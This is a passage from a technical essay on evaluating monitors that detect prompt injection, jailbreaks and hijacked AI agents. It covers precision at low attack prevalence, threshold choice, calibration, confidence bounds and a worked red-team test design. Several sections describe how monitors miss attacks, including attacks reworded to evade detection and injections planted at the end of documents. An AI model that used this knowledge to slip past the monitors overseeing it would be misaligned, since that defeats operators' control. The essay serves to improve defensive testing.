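| Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
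| 90% | 63.8% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 79.0% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 76.9% |
| 1% | 97.6% | 23.3% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 2.9% |

The monitor misses 40% of attacks in every row. A developer could raise its accuracy by adding harmless cases to the test, or raise its precision by adding attacks. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the proportion of attacks in the test, so a report should give both, along with the precision at the proportion of attacks an operator expects.

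### Precision when attacks are rare

Let π be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of N cases, πN are harmful, and the monitor flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the harmful share of everything it flags:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Abbasi and colleagues applied this formula to their combined detector, which had an AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift. At its fixed threshold, recall was 0.771 and the false positive rate was 0.192. If 20 of 1,000 sessions are hijacked (π = 2%), the detector flags about 15 of them, along with about 188 of the 980 harmless sessions. Precision is then 0.076, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. On the test set, where half the traces were hijacked, the same rates give a precision of about 0.80.

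Published tests rarely include a realistic share of attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share.

The formula is easier to use as odds:

odds that an alert is real = π / (1 − π) × r / f

For the combined detector, the ratio of recall to false positive rate (r / f) is about 4. At 2% prevalence the starting odds are 1 to 49, so an alert raises them to about 1 to 12. For at least half the alerts to be real, r / f would have to be at least 49, which at this recall means a false positive rate of 1.6% or less.

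A monitor with low precision can still be useful for choosing which sessions to review. An analyst who reviews the roughly 200 flagged sessions will find 15 hijacked ones, compared with about four in 200 sessions picked at random. But automatically stopping every flagged session would interrupt almost a fifth of harmless sessions.

AlignmentCheck, which transferred well to AgentDojo, has the same problem. With Llama as the judge, its precision at 2% prevalence would be 0.096 on AgentDojo and 0.073 on AgentDrift. With Claude as the judge, it would be 0.320 and 0.054.

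These calculations assume that recall and the false positive rate stay the same as prevalence changes. But if prevalence rises because of a new kind of attack, the monitor may catch a smaller share of the new attacks than of the old ones, which would lower recall.

### Which harmless cases the test includes

The false positive rate depends on which harmless cases the testers choose. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary AgentDrift traces and 38.7% of the hard negatives. The reported rate of 19.2% is an average over a test set in which 27% of the harmless traces were hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, the choice of harmless cases alone changes precision by a factor of three:

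| Harmless cases | False positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary traces only | 11.8% | 0.117 |
| 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 0.039 |

The right mixture varies by operator. If a report gives the false-positive rate for each type of harmless case, operators can weight the rates to match their own work. An operator who expects 5% of harmless sessions to resemble attacks would calculate a combined rate of 0.95 × 11.8% + 0.05 × 38.7%, or about 13.1%, which gives a precision of 0.107.

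### Choosing a threshold without the test cases

A tester who chooses the threshold after seeing the test scores can fit it to chance features of those cases. For example, if the highest-scoring harmless case in a small test scores 0.31, a threshold of 0.32 gives no false alarms, but harmless cases in another sample might score 0.4 or 0.5 and trigger them. The developer should therefore set the threshold on separate data and keep it fixed during the test.

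In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) test Gate, their company Constellation Network's monitor for prompt injections and jailbreaks. They use 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets, with five-fold cross-validation, and apply the same threshold to all 16 datasets. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those that flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts. They also report results at a threshold of 0.5, which maximises F1 without that limit.

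| | At most 1% false positives | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| False positive rate | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Precision | 99.6% | 98.5% |
| F1 | 97.4% | 98.7% |

F1 is higher at the threshold of 0.5, even though that threshold produces four times as many false alarms as the stricter one. False alarms hardly affect the score because few of the prompts were harmless. About 73% were attacks, a share calculated from the paper's baseline for a monitor that flags everything. If only 2% of prompts were attacks, the same error rates would give the stricter threshold a precision of 66% and an F1 of 78%, compared with 32% and 49% for the threshold of 0.5. It was therefore a good choice to set the threshold by limiting false positives rather than by maximising F1 on this mixture.

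The paper is unclear about whether the 1% threshold was chosen using data fully separate from the test. One passage describes a search over the held-out predictions, the same ones Goehausen and Sousa scored. Another says the threshold came from separate validation data. Fitting one number to 12,111 prompts would probably inflate the results only slightly, but a reader should be able to tell which data were used.

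Using a fixed threshold also reveals weaknesses that tuning it for each dataset could hide. Gate came first on eight of the 15 datasets that had a published competitor, but its F1 was only 80.2% on BIPIA and 74.6% on ILION-Bench, a set of role-playing prompts. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that they did not test Gate against attackers who adapt to it, and that the deployed version has additional training and may score differently.

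### Comparing monitors at the same false positive rate

One monitor can catch more attacks than another because it flags more of everything. Goehausen and Sousa control for this by adjusting Gate's threshold until its false positive rate matches the one published for a competitor. On a dataset from the company Deepset, Gate had an F1 score of 88.7% and Lakera Guard had 82.3%, both at a false positive rate of 0.7%.

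Goehausen and Sousa chose each matching threshold on the same prompts they then scored, which they acknowledge slightly inflates Gate's results. On BIPIA, where they had only 125 prompts, Gate's F1 rose from 80.2% at the fixed threshold to 91.9% at a threshold that produced no false alarms there. A threshold that produces no false alarms in such a small sample could produce many elsewhere.

Two other choices favour Gate. For competitors other than Lakera, the main comparison table includes a matched result only if the new threshold improves Gate's score. On three datasets, Lakera's false positive rate was unknown, so Goehausen and Sousa set Gate's to 1%. One of these comparisons produced Gate's largest lead over Lakera, 99.5% to 69.3%, but the two products may have had very different false positive rates.

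The comparison would be fairer if each developer set a threshold for the same target false positive rate, such as 1%, on a shared set of harmless cases. The testers would then score all the monitors on different cases and report their actual false positive rates.

### When a fixed threshold meets new attacks

A threshold that flags 1% of harmless cases in one dataset may flag a very different share in another. Biswas (2026) tested this in *Confidently Wrong* on three released classifiers, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of the 399 harmless prompts in the Deepset dataset, then used it unchanged on other data.

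In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of attacks the classifier missed, and the second is the share of harmless texts it flagged.

| Test data | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct injections (Deepset) | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% |
| Scams and misinformation planted in documents | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% |
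| Instructions in documents that change the model's behaviour | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% |
| Harmless prompts with suspicious words | – / 46.0% | – / 19.2% | – / 13.0% |

The fourth row shows why classifiers should be compared at equal false positive rates. ProtectAI's classifier and the larger Prompt Guard both missed 69.3% of the attacks, but ProtectAI's classifier flagged nearly three times as many harmless documents. When Biswas reset each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents, the miss rates were 99.3% for ProtectAI's classifier, 96.0% for the larger Prompt Guard and 100% for the smaller one. Biswas tuned these thresholds on the test data, so these are the lowest miss rates the classifiers could have achieved at that false positive rate.

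A report should include AUROC as well as the miss rate, because the miss rate alone doesn't show whether a monitor needs a different threshold or better training. An LLM judge that Biswas tested on the same attacks missed 80.5% of them and flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents. Its AUROC was 0.909, so its scores ranked attacks well, and a different threshold would probably help. The larger Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.625, which means its scores barely separated attacks from harmless documents and it needs better training.

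The planted attacks all came from BIPIA, and Biswas always put the instruction at the end of the document. The texts were also short, with a median length of 19 tokens. The results may therefore not apply to long emails or web pages.

### Calibration and confident misses

Some operators treat a monitor's score as a probability. This is reasonable only if the monitor is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Calibration also depends on how common harmful cases are. Suppose a monitor's score of 0.8 is correct on a test set where half the cases are harmful. The odds that a case with that score is harmful are then 4 to 1. If only 2% of cases are harmful, the odds fall to 4 to 49, so only about 7.5% of cases with that score are harmful. Gate's scores were very well calibrated on its own test data, but that result applies to a mixture in which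 most prompts are attacks.

Biswas argues that the usual calibration error can hide dangerous misses because it averages over all cases. On planted scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had an overall error of 0.062, which looks good, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. The test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so the harmless ones dominated the average.

But a high error on attacks alone doesn't prove that the probabilities are wrong. A useless monitor that scored all 838 of those documents at 0.07 would be almost perfectly calibrated, because about 7% of them are attacks, yet its error on the attacks alone would be 0.93. Prompt Guard's error of 0.907 shows that it failed to detect most of the attacks, because it gave them low scores.

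Biswas also measured how confident the classifiers were when they missed an attack, by averaging one minus the score over all the misses. This average was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure, largely because the thresholds were so low, between 0.004 and 0.028. If a classifier flags everything above 0.004, every miss scores at most 0.004, so its confidence is at least 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that the average score on missed attacks was about 0.001 to 0.007, well below most of the thresholds.

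An operator who sends uncertain cases to a person for review would not have sent most of the missed attacks, because their scores were close to zero. Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring cases would give a better chance of finding such misses, although the sample would have to be large if attacks are rare.

### Intervals and repeated runs

When none of n independent attacks succeeds, testers can still put an upper bound of about 3/n on the success rate p. This bound, known as the rule of three, comes from setting the chance that all n attacks fail, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for p.

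In the auto mode test that Anthropic commissioned, 72 scenarios run ten times each produced no successful attacks in 720 attempts. The upper bound on the attack success rate is about 4.2% if each scenario counts once (n = 72). It falls to 0.42% if every attempt counts (n = 720), but that assumes ten runs of one scenario are as informative as ten different scenarios. Repeated runs share the same attack and task, so an agent that resists once is likely to resist again.

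The effective number of attempts is approximately

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where N is the total number of runs, m is the number per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. For 720 runs in groups of ten:

| Correlation ρ | Effective attempts | Upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 0.74 | 94 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.2% |

The value of 0.74 comes from *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which ran language models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The value may differ for attacks on agents. A test with no successes has no variation from which to estimate ρ, so 4.2% is the safer figure to report. Even that figure assumes the 72 scenarios are independent. If they were variations on 12 ideas, the bound would be about 22%.

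Neither bound covers attacks unlike those in the sample, such as the one that an outside researcher later reported.

When a test does find some failures, a cluster bootstrap gives a suitable interval:

1. Draw 72 scenarios at random from the original 72, allowing repeats, and keep all ten runs of each one.
2. Calculate the success rate in this new sample.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

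*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups in this way. The method does not work when the original data contain no successes, because every new sample also has a rate of zero.

Treating repeated runs of the same task as independent can make results look much more precise than they are. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each and reports that intervals that keep each task's runs together are typically about 1.5 times as wide as those based on single attempts. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, the correct intervals were about twice as wide. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors, the usual measure of sampling error, could be more than three times as large after grouping related questions.

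The right interval also depends on whether the claim covers only the tested attacks or similar ones too. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Running each of the 72 scenarios ten times gives a precise estimate of how often those attacks work. The precision of an estimate for other attacks of the same kind is limited mainly by the number of scenarios, so a tester with money for 720 runs would usually learn more about such attacks by running 720 different scenarios once each.

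False positive rates need confidence intervals too. Abbasi and colleagues' word-count detector flagged none of 825 harmless AgentDrift traces, but its actual false positive rate could still be about 0.4%. At 2% prevalence, that would reduce its precision from 100% to about 77%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor flags fewer than one in 1,000 harmless actions, a tester would need to run it on about 3,000 independent harmless actions with no false alarms.

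### A complete test of an invented monitor

Suppose a company has built a monitor for a coding agent's commands and wants to publish its results. A complete test would have seven steps:

1. The developer freezes the rules, model, prompt and threshold. The threshold comes from the company's own data, where it flags 1% of harmless commands.
2. The testers register their plan for the analysis, including the treatment of failed runs.
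3. Outsiders who have not seen the rules write 200 attacks, 40 in each of five families. They also collect 2,000 ordinary harmless commands and 200 hard negatives.
4. Two people label every case blind, and a third settles disagreements.
5. The testers score the frozen monitor once, together with a simple keyword rule. If the keyword rule does almost as well, the test may be easy to pass without recognising harm.
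6. A red team then attacks the monitor. It has 20 goals in each family and 50 attempts at each goal, and it sees every verdict.
7. The testers publish the in-house, independent and adaptive results separately.

How failed runs are counted can change a monitor's false positive rate. When Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with Claude on AgentDojo, the model refused to answer 174 times. They followed the software's default and counted each refusal as a flag. Excluding the refusals would have lowered the false positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

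The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends several of the same practices. It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring in advance, compare automated scoring with human judgments, and record every change to the procedure and its effect. It does not cover red-teaming, so it does not address the sixth step.

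The invented results might look like this:

| Attack family | In-house recall | Independent recall | 95% interval | Goals the red team failed to reach |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Destructive commands | 100% | 95% (38 of 40) | 83–99% | 16 of 20 |
| Planted instructions | 99% | 90% (36 of 40) | 77–96% | 8 of 20 |
| Secrets sent outside | 98% | 85% (34 of 40) | 71–93% | 10 of 20 |
| Disguised commands | 97% | 55% (22 of 40) | 40–69% | 1 of 20 |
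| Multi-step theft | 96% | 25% (10 of 40) | 14–40% | 0 of 20 |

Nothing in the in-house test results indicates a problem with the last two families. The intervals are calculated as if the 40 attacks in each family were independent. They would be wider if the outsiders had produced those 40 by writing eight attacks in five versions each.

The red team reaches a goal only if the monitor allows the attack and the agent carries it out. Counting evasion alone would overstate the danger, because disguising an attack can weaken it. When Biswas had a language model reword injections to avoid detection, the larger Prompt Guard's miss rate rose from 59.3% to 98.9%, but the share of injections that worked on a target model fell from 38.5% to 15.4%.

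The report would also give the false positive rate for each type of harmless command. Suppose the monitor flags 24 of the 2,000 ordinary commands (1.2%, interval 0.8–1.8%) and 30 of the 200 hard negatives (15%, interval 11–21%). The threshold would then have worked reasonably well on ordinary commands. Readers could use the separate rates to calculate precision for their own mix of commands.

Once the developer uses the results to improve the monitor, the new version's score on these 200 attacks belongs in the in-house column.

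### Combining attack families into one score

Buyers often want a single figure, and the result depends heavily on how the testers weight the families. Suppose planted instructions make up 50% of real attacks on the invented monitor, destructive commands 25%, stolen secrets 20%, disguised commands 4% and multi-step theft 1%. The same independent results then give three very different scores:

| Method | Recall |
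|---|---:|
| Weighted by expected frequency | 88% |
| All families weighted equally | 70% |
| Worst family | 25% |

Weighting each type of attack by its expected frequency is the best way to estimate how many attacks will get through, if the operator has good records and attackers do not adapt. Records may undercount the attacks that existing monitors miss. They also go out of date if attackers learn that multi-step theft works and start using it more often.

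Equal weighting is useful when nobody knows how common each kind of attack is, because it prevents the largest dataset from dominating the result. Gate's recall was 95.4% when Goehausen and Sousa pooled all the prompts and 92.7% when they averaged over datasets. Neither figure estimates recall in use, since the size of a public dataset has little to do with how common its attacks are. An equally weighted average also depends on how the testers define a family. Splitting destructive commands into three families would raise the invented monitor's average from 70% to 77% without changing any of its verdicts.

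The attack family with the lowest recall matters most when attackers can observe the monitor and retry (see the discussion of adaptive attacks). But the lowest of several scores is partly due to chance. If a monitor's true recall is 90% on each of ten families and testers use 20 attacks per family, the lowest observed recall will be 80% or less about three times in four. Testers should therefore retest the weakest family with new attacks before relying on its score.

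An operator who can estimate the damage from each kind of attack should include it:

expected damage = Σ (number of attacks × miss rate × damage per success)

This calculation assumes that every missed attack succeeds, so it gives an upper estimate. Out of 100 attacks with the frequencies above, the monitor would miss about five planted instructions and fewer than one multi-step theft. If a theft did 100 times as much damage as a planted instruction, missed thefts would account for about 15 times as much expected damage as missed planted instructions, even though thefts contribute almost nothing to the frequency-weighted recall.
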